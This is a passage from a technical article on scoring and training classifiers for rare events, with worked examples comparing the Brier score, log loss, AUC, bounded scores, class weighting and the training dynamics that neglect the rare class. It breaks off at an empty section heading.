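Suppose a second model doesn't distinguish the 4% group from the 0.2% group. It gives all 99,000 of those cases their combined event rate of 0.55% and still gives 46% to the top group. A third model separates the 0.2% group from the rest but doesn't distinguish the 4% group from the 46% group, so it gives those 10,000 cases their combined event rate of 8.2%. Both models are calibrated, as is the first.

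| Model | Accuracy at 0.5 | Brier score | Log loss | Cost at *r* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 99.0% | 0.00774 | 0.0350 | 18,180 |
| 0.2% and 4% merged | 99.0% | 0.00785 (+1.5%) | 0.0404 (+15.5%) | 27,540 (+51.5%) |
| 4% and 46% merged | 99.0% | 0.00932 (+20.5%) | 0.0413 (+18.1%) | 18,180 (+0%) |

Merging the two lower groups raises the user's cost by 50% but the Brier score by only 1.5%, a change nobody would notice on a small test set.

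The gap arises because the measures weight users' thresholds differently. The merged model changes decisions only for users with thresholds between 0.2% and 4%, which correspond to cost ratios between 499 and 24. Users with thresholds between 0.2% and 0.55% now raise alarms for the whole 0.2% group, and those with thresholds between 0.55% and 4% no longer raise alarms for the 4% group. The rise in each measure therefore depends on how much of the measure comes from the 0.2% to 4% range and how much costs rise within it.

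| Measure | Share of the full model's score from thresholds of 0.2–4% | Rise within that range | Overall rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 0% | none counted | 0% |
| Brier score | 3.6% | 42% | 1.5% |
| Log loss | 25.6% | 61% | 15.5% |
| Cost at *r* = 50 | 100% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Within the range the damage is of a similar size on all three of the lower rows. The Brier score barely registers it because the range supplies less than 4% of the total. (The sum also confirms the factor of two: the extra cost, averaged evenly over *c*, comes to 5.91 per 100,000 cases, and the Brier score rises by 11.81.)

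The third model is more worrying for anyone who selects models by their scores. Merging the upper groups doesn't raise costs for a user with *r* = 50, who should raise an alarm for both groups anyway. Yet this model does worse on both the Brier score and log loss than the one that costs the user 9,360 more. Both scores correctly penalise the merger because it harms users with thresholds between 4% and 46%, but this user's threshold is outside that range. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) notes that different proper scoring rules quite often rank the same real forecasts differently too.

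### What a ranking measure takes for granted

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. It seems to avoid costs altogether, because it needs no threshold and asks nothing of the user. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed that it has cost ratios in it all the same. For a calibrated model with base rate π,

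AUC = 1 − (average cost per case)/(2π(1 − π)),

where the average runs over users whose values of *c* follow the distribution of the model's own predicted probabilities.

In the three-group model, 90% of the predictions are 0.2%, so AUC puts 90% of its weight on a cost ratio of 499. Another 9% goes to a ratio of 24 and the last 1% to a ratio of about 1.2. The average cost per case is 0.00232, and AUC is 0.883. Merging the two lower groups moves 99% of the weight to a cost ratio of 182, even though the users haven't changed. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. How bad a miss is relative to a false alarm depends on the problem, not on which classifier is used.

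The objection is sound in principle, but in this example AUC ranks the two models correctly at *r* = 50. It falls to 0.727 for the model that merges the lower groups and only to 0.864 for the one that merges the upper groups. The ranking is correct because this user happens to have a large cost ratio. When events are rare, most predictions are tiny, so most of the weight falls on large cost ratios. At *r* = 5, the model with the merged upper groups never raises an alarm and costs 5,000, against 3,240 for the other, yet AUC is still higher for it. As Flores and colleagues point out, there is no principled reason to treat the base rate as an estimate of the cost ratio.

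Hand's replacement, the H measure, uses the same distribution of *c* for all classifiers. His default weight is proportional to *c*(1 − *c*), which he chose because he thought a uniform distribution gave too much weight to absurdly extreme cost ratios. He calls the default partly arbitrary and tells researchers who know more about their costs to use that knowledge, as they should when events are rare and misses are costly. The default treats classifiers consistently but gives little weight to the cost ratios that matter in this case, so merging the two lower groups raises the average cost by only about 0.13%, less than a tenth of the rise in the Brier score.

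Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri defended AUC against Hand's criticism in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* and developed the argument in *Threshold Choice Methods* (2018). They point out that a model has no expected cost until somebody decides how to set the threshold. The Brier score gives the expected cost if users trust the probabilities and set the threshold equal to *c*, while AUC gives it if they use only the ranking and raise alarms for a share of cases that depends on their costs.

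The difference can be large. In one of their examples, model A ranks cases better (AUC 0.79 against 0.67) and model B has the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33). Users who trust the probabilities lose 0.328 on average with A and 0.231 with B. Users who go by rank lose 0.188 with A and 0.248 with B. The lowest of these four losses comes from A, the model with the worse Brier score, when users go by its ranking.

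For rare events, though, their rank-based rule is hard to recommend. It sets the share of cases that get an alarm equal to the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm. With *r* = 50, that means alarms in 98% of cases, which in the three-group example would cost about 97,000 instead of 18,180. AUC makes more sense when a quota limits the number of alarms and nobody yet knows its size, which is the use Flores and colleagues recommend it for.

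### Averaging only over plausible cost ratios

Researchers rarely report the scores that average over thresholds by design. In their survey of conference papers, Flores and colleagues found proper scoring rules in fewer than 15% of papers overall and in fewer than 5% at ICML, where accuracy led. At the health conference, the ranking measure AUC led with 78.8%. A language model read the papers and a stronger one checked its reading, but people checked only a handful, so the exact shares deserve little trust. The general pattern is still clear. Developers commonly train with log loss, which covers every cost ratio, and then choose among the models with accuracy, which covers only one.

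Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that reporting the Brier score would not be an improvement for clinical work, because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would consider. Someone deciding on a biopsy might set the threshold at a risk of 5% or 20%, but is unlikely to set it at 90%. They preferred net benefit at a chosen threshold, which is the share of cases that are hits minus 1/*r* times the share that are false alarms. This is Peirce's 1884 profit formula with the profit on a hit set to 1. Plotting net benefit against the threshold gives a decision curve.

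Flores and colleagues accept the complaint and repair the score. The user names the lowest and highest plausible values of *c*, say *a* and *b*, and the average runs only between them. The calculation is short. Move every prediction below *a* up to *a* and every prediction above *b* down to *b*, then compute the Brier score. Subtract the Brier score that perfect foresight would get under the same limits, and divide by 2(*b* − *a*). Moving the predictions works because a user whose threshold lies between *a* and *b* treats a prediction of 0.01% just like a prediction of *a*. A similar formula exists for log loss. (As printed, its signs are reversed and the costs come out negative.)

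To test the repair they regenerated the simulated data of Assel and colleagues, in which a fifth of the patients have the disease. Some of the results:

| Test | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) | Brier score for 5–20% only (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Well calibrated | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
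| Highly specific | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Severely underestimates risk | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The ordinary Brier score ranks the highly specific test first and the highly sensitive test second from last. Yet the sensitive test is the best option for a doctor who acts at 5%, and so considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The bounded score gives the same ranking as net benefit at 5%, except that it places treating everyone slightly below the specific test. This difference is reasonable because the bounded score also counts doctors who act at higher thresholds, and the benefit of treating everyone falls to zero by a threshold of 20%.

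So Assel and colleagues were right about the score they criticised, but the reply shows that averaging can still be useful to people who know their cost ratio only roughly. Flores and colleagues object to averaging net benefit over the same range instead, because net benefit holds the value of a hit fixed. Patients may agree on what survival is worth but disagree about the burden of treatment, in which case the net value of treating a sick patient should vary with the threshold. The Brier score allows for that, but it assumes that treatment is equally burdensome for the sick and the healthy, and that the harm of an untreated illness is the same for everyone.

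Zhu, Zheng and Chan prefer a smooth weight that peaks at a threshold chosen by experts. This avoids an abrupt cutoff, but someone must then specify how quickly the weight falls away from the peak, and Flores and colleagues doubt that clinicians can. It is easier to ask users for a lower and an upper limit on *r*. In the three-group example, limits of 25 and 100 are enough to show that merging the lower groups raises the average cost over that range by 36%, while merging the upper groups doesn't raise it at all.

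Model rankings can reverse just as sharply on real data. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at raised risk of breast cancer, and guidelines put the risk at which treatment is worthwhile between 1.66% and 3%, which implies cost ratios between about 59 and 32. Flores and colleagues compared four models on a large screening dataset, one of which they had modified to use an internal threshold of 2%. The modified model was the worst by the usual scores, with a Brier score of 0.0415 versus 0.0263 for the others and a log loss of 0.193 versus about 0.155. For thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best, with a bounded Brier score about 18% lower than the rest. It kept its lead when the two limits were changed moderately, but lost it as the range widened towards all possible thresholds.

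The bounded score has a drawback for training because it is proper but not strictly proper. It scores all predictions below *a* the same, accurate or not. Training on it alone would not teach a model to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million if both were below *a*, and the model would be of little use to anyone whose cost ratio fell outside the limits.

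## Why training on the average can neglect the rare class

The examples so far used models that already had their probabilities, but training has to find those probabilities first. With a proper scoring rule, an average loss can in principle teach a model everything the data contain about a rare event. But non-events make up nearly all of the average, which affects how soon the model learns about the event and sometimes whether it learns at all.

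### A thousand steps of gradient descent

Most neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. At each step, a program calculates how changing each adjustable number in the model would affect the training loss, then moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Classifiers usually compute a score *z* for each case and turn it into a probability with the *sigmoid* function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). With log loss, each case pushes its own score by *y* − *p*, where *y* is 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event. If the predicted probability is 30%, an event pushes its score up by 0.7 and a non-event pushes its score down by 0.3.

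The three-group example has 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are events. A simple model of these cases might have only two adjustable numbers. One is a constant that applies to every case. The other is a weight that applies only to cases with a marker, which are the 1,000 riskiest and include 460 of the events. Both numbers start at zero, so the model initially gives every case a 50% probability of being an event.

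In the first step, the 1,000 events push the constant up by a total of 500 and the 99,000 non-events push it down by 49,500, so it drops fast. The two pushes would balance exactly if the model had learned only the base rate and predicted 1% for every case, because 1,000 × 0.99 and 99,000 × 0.01 both equal 990.

What remains is to learn that the marker matters, and the push for that is weak. At a constant prediction of 1%, the marked cases push their weight up by 460 × 0.99 − 540 × 0.01 = 450, less than a hundredth of the net push that first moved the constant. More generally, the average push on a feature's weight at this point is

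π(1 − π) × (average of the feature among events − average among non-events),

where π is the base rate. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when half the cases are events and 0.0099 when 1% are, so the same difference in a feature produces a push 25 times weaker.

The table follows the model when each step moves each number by its average push per case.

| Step | Prediction, unmarked cases | Prediction, marked cases | Average log loss |
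|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 0.127 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0.056 |
| 500 | 1.0% | 7% | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 24% | 0.042 |
| Limit | 0.55% | 46% | 0.040 |

The first 100 training steps produce 98% of the total drop in loss. At that point, the model still gives the riskiest cases a probability of 2.4%, and training takes another 900 steps to raise it halfway to the correct 46%.

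Squared error makes the slow part even slower. On a sigmoid output, its push is 2*p*(1 − *p*) times the push from log loss. This factor is 0.5 at the start but only about 0.02 at a prediction of 1%, so the push of 450 on the marker's weight shrinks to about 9. The constant still settles at 1%, because the factor is the same for events and non-events with the same prediction. The push shrinks most for events that the model considers very unlikely. An event with a predicted probability of 0.1% pushes its score up by 0.999 under log loss but by only 0.002 under squared error. A larger step size can't fully compensate, because the factor differs from case to case.

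### The early drop in real networks

Real networks also learn the average first. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network to sort items into nested categories. Early in training, the networks gave outputs close to the average label for every input, and they learned to tell inputs apart only later. The researchers prove that this must happen in deep linear networks with constant terms, and they found signs of it in people who practised the task over three days. Their tasks did not involve rare events, but when the label marks a rare event, the average label is the event's base rate.

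Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call the effect on the rare class the *minority initial drop*. In one of their experiments, the common class was 60 times as large as the rare one. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), the network's accuracy rose to 100% on the common class and fell to zero on the rare class.

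Their explanation compares the pushes from the two classes as arrows in the space of the model's adjustable numbers. Let *C* be the length of the common class's arrow divided by the length of the rare class's, and α the angle between them. A small step along their sum lowers the loss on the rare class only if

1 + *C* cos α > 0.

When the arrows are equally long, this holds unless they point in exactly opposite directions. When *C* is 60, the angle must be below about 91°, so almost any conflict between the classes hurts the rare one. To test this, Francazi and his co-authors gave both arrows the same length at every step. After about 200 epochs, a network trained this way had passed the best performance that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500 epochs.

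Most training estimates each step from a small random batch of cases. At a base rate of 1%, a batch of 128 contains 1.3 events on average, and more than a quarter of batches contain none. The rare class's gradient is then noisy in direction as well as small, and Francazi and colleagues found that with small batches, equalising the sizes of the classes' gradients no longer prevented the drop.

The drop is less serious than it sounds, and the damage comes when the model stays at the constant prediction for a long time. A model that goes from predicting 50% for every case to predicting 1% is improving, even though its average log loss on events rises from 0.7 to 4.6. A catch rate of zero also doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing, as the three-group model showed.

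How long accuracy on the rare class stays low varies a good deal. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) reports a test on four classes of handwritten digits, two of them ten times as common as the others, in which accuracy on the rare classes began to improve only after 100 steps. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tracked each class separately on 30 two-class datasets. Accuracy on the common class reached at least 99% within three epochs, while accuracy on the rare class typically fell to zero before it recovered.

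The ratio between the classes is a poor predictor of the early drop on its own. One dataset had 110 common cases for every rare one, but its classes were so well separated that the network learned both at the same rate. Another was just as lopsided but contained about 1,290 rare examples. The drop did not occur there either, though the network learned the rare class more slowly. It did occur in a dataset with a ratio of only 36 to 1, which had just seven rare examples.

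### How long the rare class has to wait

Training can exaggerate an imbalance already in the data, an effect fairness researchers call *bias amplification*. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analyse it in *When majority rules, minority loses* by splitting the training loss into one part from the common group and another from the rare group. They call a model "stereotypical" if training on the common part alone would have led to it. They prove that when the rare part is small enough, each stereotypical model has a nearby counterpart that also accounts for the rare group.

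Gradient descent can take a long time to get from one model to another even when their parameters are close. In one experiment on two classes of photographs, with about 3% of them in the rare class, the two models' parameters differed by only 0.6%, but gradient descent took 469 epochs to get from the stereotypical model to the other one. From an ordinary random start, the network needed about 140 epochs to reach 99% accuracy on the rare class, but a rule that stopped training at 99% overall accuracy did so after about 100.

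Bachoc and colleagues also measured how much longer the rare group took to reach 90% accuracy than the data as a whole. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, they kept only 50 of the 5,000 images in one class. Across seven networks, the extra time ranged from 145% of the time the whole dataset took, for the largest network, to 450%, for the smallest. On census data where the rare group was high-income women, the extra time was 416%, and on satellite images it was 45%. The rare group made up about 3% of both datasets, so the delay depends heavily on something other than the base rate.

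Their proof doesn't show how the delay grows with rarity, because the lower bound on the catch-up time contains no term for the imbalance. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) bounds a related quantity, the time before the rare group starts to affect training. That happens once the overall gradient has shrunk to a certain size. The general bound on this time grows with the inverse square of that size for plain gradient descent, but only logarithmically as that size shrinks for Newton's method, which adjusts each step to the curvature of the loss.

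*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) starts with a toy problem that shows why training is slower for rare classes. The model learns a separate number for each class, and each step multiplies the remaining error for a class by 1 − (step size × class frequency). With a step size of 1, a class that makes up 99% of the data loses 99% of its error in a single step, while a class that makes up 1% needs 69 steps to lose half. A much larger step size would speed up the rare class but make the common class overshoot and diverge.

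When gradient descent trains a simple classifier with log loss, the loss on each class provably falls in proportion to 1/(frequency × time). A class that is 100 times rarer therefore takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Frequency would not affect this rate if every parameter moved by the same amount at each step, regardless of the size of its gradient. Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, comes close to this by dividing each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient.

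Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles and grouped the words by frequency. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while the Adam optimizer made progress on all groups. They then added about 10,000 artificial classes with five images each to a set of handwritten digits, so that these classes made up half the data. Gradient descent learned almost nothing about that half, even when every step used the full dataset, so small batches were not the main cause.

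Slow progress on rare classes is easy to notice in language modeling because rare words together make up much of the text. It can go unnoticed in a two-class problem with a 1% base rate, where it barely changes the average loss.

Adam may also help less there. Mustapha and his co-authors used Adam throughout and still saw the early drop, and Bachoc's group found similar relative delays with AdamW, a variant of Adam. This is probably because Adam evens out step sizes across a model's numbers rather than across its classes. In a language model, each word has its own output weights, but events and non-events share most of theirs. Adam should therefore help mainly when the signs of an event have their own weights, as the marker does in the two-number model.

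### Stopping too soon

Developers usually stop training when the average loss stops improving noticeably. This saves computing time and guards against *overfitting*, where a model memorises its training cases and does worse on new ones. In the two-number model, the first step lowers the loss by about 0.2, but once the model predicts 1% for every case, a step lowers it by only about 0.00002. A rule that stops training when ten steps improve the loss by less than 0.001 would end the run before step 100, when the model's prediction for the marked cases is still below 3%.

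Accuracy is an even worse guide to when to stop training. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 50 rare images, a network could misclassify all of them and still be 99.9% accurate.

The same problem arises when developers choose between finished models. Merging the 4% group with the 0.2% group barely changed the Brier score, so a developer comparing Brier scores might well pick a checkpoint from before the network learned to separate them.

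More training fixes this kind of neglect, at least on the training data. This is the most hopeful case because the model is still approaching the right answer when training stops.

### What more training does not cure

Some neglect would remain even if training reached the minimum of its loss. *Regularisation* adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, usually to limit overfitting. The common form, weight decay, adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the marker's signal has to pass through two weights in a row, as in a network with a hidden layer, so that its effect is their product. The smallest possible penalty for an effect of size *u* is λ*u*, which occurs when the two weights are equally large. The effect therefore lowers the total loss only if the average loss without the penalty, starting from the constant prediction, initially falls by more than λ per unit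 of *u*.

In the two-number model, that push is 450/100,000 = 0.0045. A weight decay of 0.0005, a common setting, would let the model learn the marker, but a weight decay of 0.005 would keep the marker's effect at zero however long training lasted. If the event were ten times rarer, with 100 events in 100,000 cases and 46 of them among 100 marked cases, the push would fall to 0.00046. Then even a weight decay of 0.0005 would suppress the marker, although it raises the probability of the event from 0.1% to 46%.

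Networks with several rare classes can fail in a related way. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified network that keeps the last layer and lets everything below it produce any features up to a size limit. They predicted mathematically that above a certain finite imbalance, the last layer would treat all the rare classes identically, giving each the same probability whatever the input. They called this *minority collapse* and then found it in two standard types of image network. A network that sorts machine faults might separate faults from normal running but not tell one rare fault from another. An event/non-event model can't collapse in this sense, because it has only one rare class.

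Fang and colleagues described minority collapse as a fundamental limit on deep learning with rare classes. Later work makes it look more like a consequence of the settings. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived the exact point at which it starts in the simplified network, which is when the regularisation strength exceeds

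√(examples per rare class)/(all examples).

In *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024) found an exact threshold at which rare classes collapse in networks whose features cannot be negative, as is common in practice. They tested it on an image network with five classes of 500 examples and five of 100. For the smaller classes, the formula gives √100/3,000, or 0.0033, and they collapsed at that value.

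The imbalance needed for collapse therefore depends on the regularisation. With strong regularisation of 0.005, Hong and Ling saw collapse when the common classes were only about three times as large as the rare ones. In Fang's experiments, according to *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022), collapse took a ratio above 1,000 at a weight decay of 0.0005 and about 100 at 0.005. Hong and Ling's 0.005 is not directly comparable with Fang's, because Hong and Ling also penalised the features. *Imbalance Trouble* also proves that, for any finite imbalance, weak enough regularisation prevents collapse. When collapse is suspected, it therefore makes sense to lower the regularisation before training for longer.

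Avoiding collapse does not help if there are too few examples to learn from. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained networks on three image datasets, each with five common classes and five rare ones, until the networks made no errors on the training data. They then tested the networks on equal numbers of images from every class.

| Dataset | Test error, common classes (100:1) | Test error, rare classes (100:1) | Same rare classes when training was balanced |
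|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.02% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 4.8% | 28.6% | 6.7% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 9.7% | 98.1% | 13.8% |

A network trained on photographs, with common classes outnumbering rare ones 100:1, correctly labelled every rare-class photograph in training but got 98% of new ones wrong. With 50 examples of each rare class, it could memorise them without learning what they had in common. The same ratio did far less harm with digits, which are much simpler.

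Part of that 98% may come from how the networks chose a class rather than from what they learned. The rare classes were 100 times rarer than the common ones in training but just as frequent in the test, and the networks picked the class they rated most likely. Correcting the odds for the new base rates, as described earlier, might recover some of the lost accuracy, though we can't tell how much from error rates alone.

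Mustapha and colleagues saw the same pattern on their smaller datasets, where networks eventually fitted the rare training cases but did poorly on new ones. Their test results for the smallest datasets are weak evidence, since a fifth of seven rare examples leaves only one or two cases to test on. For the simplified network, Hong and Ling prove that the effect of a fixed class ratio on the learned features fades as the dataset grows, as long as the regularisation weakens in step. So learning from 10,000 events among a million cases is much easier than learning from ten among a thousand, although the base rate is 1% in both.

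Limited capacity can also make neglect permanent. Suppose a model can divide the three-group cases into only two groups. Merging the two lower groups raises log loss by less than merging the two upper ones, so training on log loss would merge the lower groups. Squared error leads to the same choice by a wider margin. This is the wrong merger for a user with a cost ratio of 50, as the last section showed. More training would not change the choice, because it already gives the lowest loss possible with two groups.

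Developers can tell these cases apart by tracking the average log loss on events alone, on both the training data and new data. At a base rate of 1%, a model that always predicts 1% has a loss of 4.6 on events. The three-group model, whose probabilities are exactly right, has a loss of 2.6.

| Log loss on events | Likely cause | Does more training help? |
|---|---|---|
| Still falling on new cases | Training has not finished | Yes |
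| Flat near 4.6, even on training data | Strong regularisation, too small a model, uninformative features or very slow learning | Only if learning is merely slow |
| Low on training data, high on new cases | Too few events, so the model memorised them | No, and it may do harm |

The middle row is the hardest to interpret, because a long plateau can look like the end of training. A short run with weaker regularisation or a larger model is a quick way to check whether it is. If neither changes the loss on events, the features may not contain the information needed to predict them.

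## Putting the costs into training

In the examples so far, the cost ratio *r* affected only the threshold, which was set after training. Many developers put it into the training loss instead, usually by *class weighting*, which multiplies the loss on every event by a constant *w*. If the model learns perfectly, the two approaches produce the same alarms. Real models learn imperfectly, and the evidence about which approach suits them better is mixed.

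### What a weight does to an ideal learner

Take a group of cases in which the event occurs with probability *q*, and suppose the model gives all of them the output *p*. With weight *w* on events, the average log loss in the group is

−*wq* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

The slope is zero when *wq*/*p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), so the best output is

*p* = *wq*/(*wq* + 1 − *q*).

The weight multiplies the odds of the event by *w*. The Brier score leads to the same formula. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for every loss that only the true probability minimises.

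The output exceeds 0.5 when *wq* > 1 − *q*, or equivalently when *q* > 1/(1 + *w*). Weighting events by *r* and using a cutoff of 0.5 therefore gives the same alarms as using no weights and a cutoff of 1/(1 + *r*). In the three-group example (90,000 cases at 0.2%, 9,000 at 4% and 1,000 at 46%), a weight of 50 changes the three probabilities to 9.1%, 67.6% and 97.7%. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model then raises alarms for the upper two groups, which is the best policy for a user with *r* = 50.

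These outputs are no longer probabilities of the event. To recover the probabilities, divide the odds by *w*, which gives *q* = *p*/(*p* + *w*(1 − *p*)). Or leave the outputs alone and move the threshold to

*t* = *w*/(*w* + *r*).

This equals 0.5 when *w* = *r*, and the familiar 1/(1 + *r*) when there are no weights.

### Charging for the same miss twice

If one person weights the loss by *r* and another, perhaps unaware of this, sets the threshold at 1/(1 + *r*), they count the cost ratio twice. With *r* = 50, an alarm then requires output odds above 1/50, which means true odds above 1/2,500, or a probability above 1/2,501 (about 0.04%). Even the lowest group, at 0.2%, is above this threshold, so the system raises an alarm for all 100,000 cases, at a cost of 99,000. Never raising an alarm would cost 50,000, and counting the cost ratio once would cost 18,180.

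The mistake is easier to make when the weights were meant for something else. Developers often weight each class by the inverse of its frequency so that both count equally in the loss. At a base rate of 1%, this gives each event 99 times the weight of a non-event. A cut at 0.5 then treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, even though nobody chose that ratio. In the three-group example, this does no harm to a user with *r* = 50, because the best policy is the same for every ratio from 24 to 499. For a user with *r* = 10, however, the resulting policy costs 10,980, compared with 10,000 for ignoring the model and 5,940 for raising an alarm only for the top group. If someone later lowers the threshold to 1/51 to account for costs, the effective ratio becomes 99 × 50 = 4,950.

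A quick check for calibration is to average the model's outputs over a fresh, representative sample of cases. A calibrated model's outputs average to the base rate. With a weight of 50, the outputs in the three-group example average 15%, although only 1% of the cases are events.

### Resampling and modified losses

Class weighting has several relatives. They differ in what the developer changes, but most of them lead an ideal learner to the same place.

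| Method | What it changes | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|
| Class weighting | Multiplies the loss on events by *w* | True odds × *w* |
| Oversampling | Includes each event *w* times | True odds × *w* |
| Undersampling | Keeps one non-event in *w* | True odds × *w* |
| Logit adjustment | Subtracts ln *w* from the event's score during training only | True odds × *w* |
| Focal loss | Shrinks the loss on cases the model already predicts well | Pulled towards 50% |

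Focal loss works differently from the other methods. It multiplies each case's log loss by (1 − the probability given to the actual outcome)^γ. With the common setting γ = 2 and no class weights, an ideal learner would give the three groups probabilities of 9%, 23% and 48.5%. A threshold of 0.5 would still raise no alarms, and a threshold of 1/51 would raise one for every case. The groups stay in the same order, so a threshold between 9% and 23% would work for *r* = 50, but the loss itself doesn't specify that threshold.

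Methods with the same ideal output can perform very differently on limited data. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) compared several on TabPFN-2.5, a network pretrained on synthetic tables. TabPFN-2.5 reads labelled examples as part of its input and predicts new cases without further training, so there is no loss to weight. The researchers set events to between 5% and 30% of the examples in 11 datasets and measured the average of accuracy on events and accuracy on non-events.

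| Correction | Average accuracy over the two classes |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0% |
| Threshold moved from 0.5 to the base rate | 79.3% |
| Undersampling | 77.9% |
| Adding synthetic events | 69.1% |
| Oversampling | 62.1% |

Oversampling did worse than doing nothing, which McDowell and colleagues attribute to the network fitting the repeated examples too closely. Undersampling threw away data but came close to the best result, and it reduces the computation the network needs. McDowell and colleagues also describe the uncorrected network as biased towards the common class. That description may be misleading, because half the cases in their test sets were events. A network with exactly the right probabilities for a base rate of 5% would also look biased on those test sets, and moving the threshold corrects for that apparent bias.

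### When the model is too simple

Weighting missed events more heavily in training changes only the scale of a model's output if the model can represent the true probabilities. Otherwise, the weights also affect which distinctions the model learns, which is the best theoretical reason to use them.

The earlier model, which can divide the cases in the three-group example into only two groups, merges the lower two when trained without weights. This is the wrong choice for a user with *r* = 50. With a weight of 50 on events, merging the lower two raises the loss by 37%, while merging the upper two raises it by only 9%. Weighted training would therefore merge the upper two, which keeps the distinction this user needs and lowers the cost from 27,540 to 18,180. No threshold could achieve that after unweighted training, because the model would give the 4% group and the 0.2% group the same output.

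The best weight may differ from *r*. Bach, Heckerman and Horvitz (2006), in *Considering Cost Asymmetry in Learning Classifiers*, studied linear classifiers, which can only draw a straight boundary between the classes. Training one minimises a smooth substitute for the operational cost, such as squared error. When no straight boundary matches the true probabilities, the boundary that minimises the substitute may not minimise the operational cost, even with unlimited data.

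Bach and colleagues analyzed very large and very small cost ratios for data drawn from mixtures of bell-shaped clusters. They found that the best ratio for training is almost always less extreme than the real one. In one of the two typical cases, training with too extreme a ratio gives a classifier that does worse than treating every case alike. At moderate ratios, a training ratio more extreme than the real one can work better.

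They then tried 1,000 cost settings on each of 11 datasets with support vector machines, linear classifiers that leave the widest possible gap between the classes. Using the real costs as weights, with no tuning, was never significantly better than also tuning the threshold on held-out data, and on eight datasets it was significantly worse for at least some settings. Tuning the weights as well improved results further on eight datasets. On one artificial dataset, at the setting with the largest improvement, the cost fell from 37 to about 1.5.

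The selected training weights sometimes differed widely from the real costs. On census data, where misses were about 18 times as costly as false alarms, the selected classifier was trained with equal weights. On radar data, where the ratio was 14, it was trained with false alarms weighted 14 times as heavily as misses. These were the most striking settings for each dataset, and each weight was chosen using a single split of the data, so the results may be partly due to chance. Bach and colleagues found no general rule for choosing weights and recommend training with many weights, then keeping the classifier with the lowest real cost on held-out data. For support vector machines, this takes little more computing than training once.

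### When the network can fit everything

Many large neural networks can fit every label in their training data. Once a network does so with near certainty, its loss is close to zero on both events and non-events, so multiplying the loss on events by 50 has almost no effect.

In *Training Over-parameterized Models with Non-decomposable Objectives*, Narasimhan and Menon compared ways of putting costs into training, using an image network and 10,000 photographs in ten classes. They gave aeroplanes increasingly large weights and measured accuracy on new photographs using the same weights. Weighting the loss barely improved on ordinary training. The network became slightly better at recognising aeroplanes but much worse at recognising the other classes. Logit adjustment did much better than weighting the loss.

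The two methods have the same ideal output, so the difference in their results must arise during training. Logit adjustment with *w* = 50 subtracts 3.9 from an event's score before computing the loss, so the score must be 3.9 higher to give the same loss. This leaves a wider margin around the events in the training data, which makes new events more likely to fall on the right side of the boundary. Weighting does not require this margin once the network has fitted the data.

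Kang and Mussmann, who derive costs from disagreement among labellers, cite a 2019 finding by Byrd and Lipton that the effect of weights fades as training continues if the network can separate the classes perfectly. In their own experiments, Kang and Mussmann used the costs as weights, as sampling rates, as a rule for discarding low-cost cases and as numbers for the model to predict. The improvements were inconsistent or absent, even though the same costs made a large difference to how well the models scored in evaluation.

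Even the newer losses do not reliably help when events are very rare. In *Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data*, Lieberman, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained 512 networks to tell cats from dogs with one class 100 times as common as the other. They varied three settings of the loss, which were a class weight, a shift added to the scores and a multiplier on the scores. AUC, the ranking measure, ranged from 0.58 to 0.74, but the three settings together explained only 11% of its variance. The shift alone explained 95% of the variance in the share of rare cases caught at a threshold of 0.5.

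Changing the loss reliably changed how many alarms the networks raised, but its effect on how well they separated the classes was much less predictable. Adjusting the decision threshold also changes the number of alarms, and it takes less computation. Lieberman and colleagues got better and steadier results at severe imbalances by training one network over a range of these losses and giving it the current loss settings as an extra input.

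### Weights and plain accuracy

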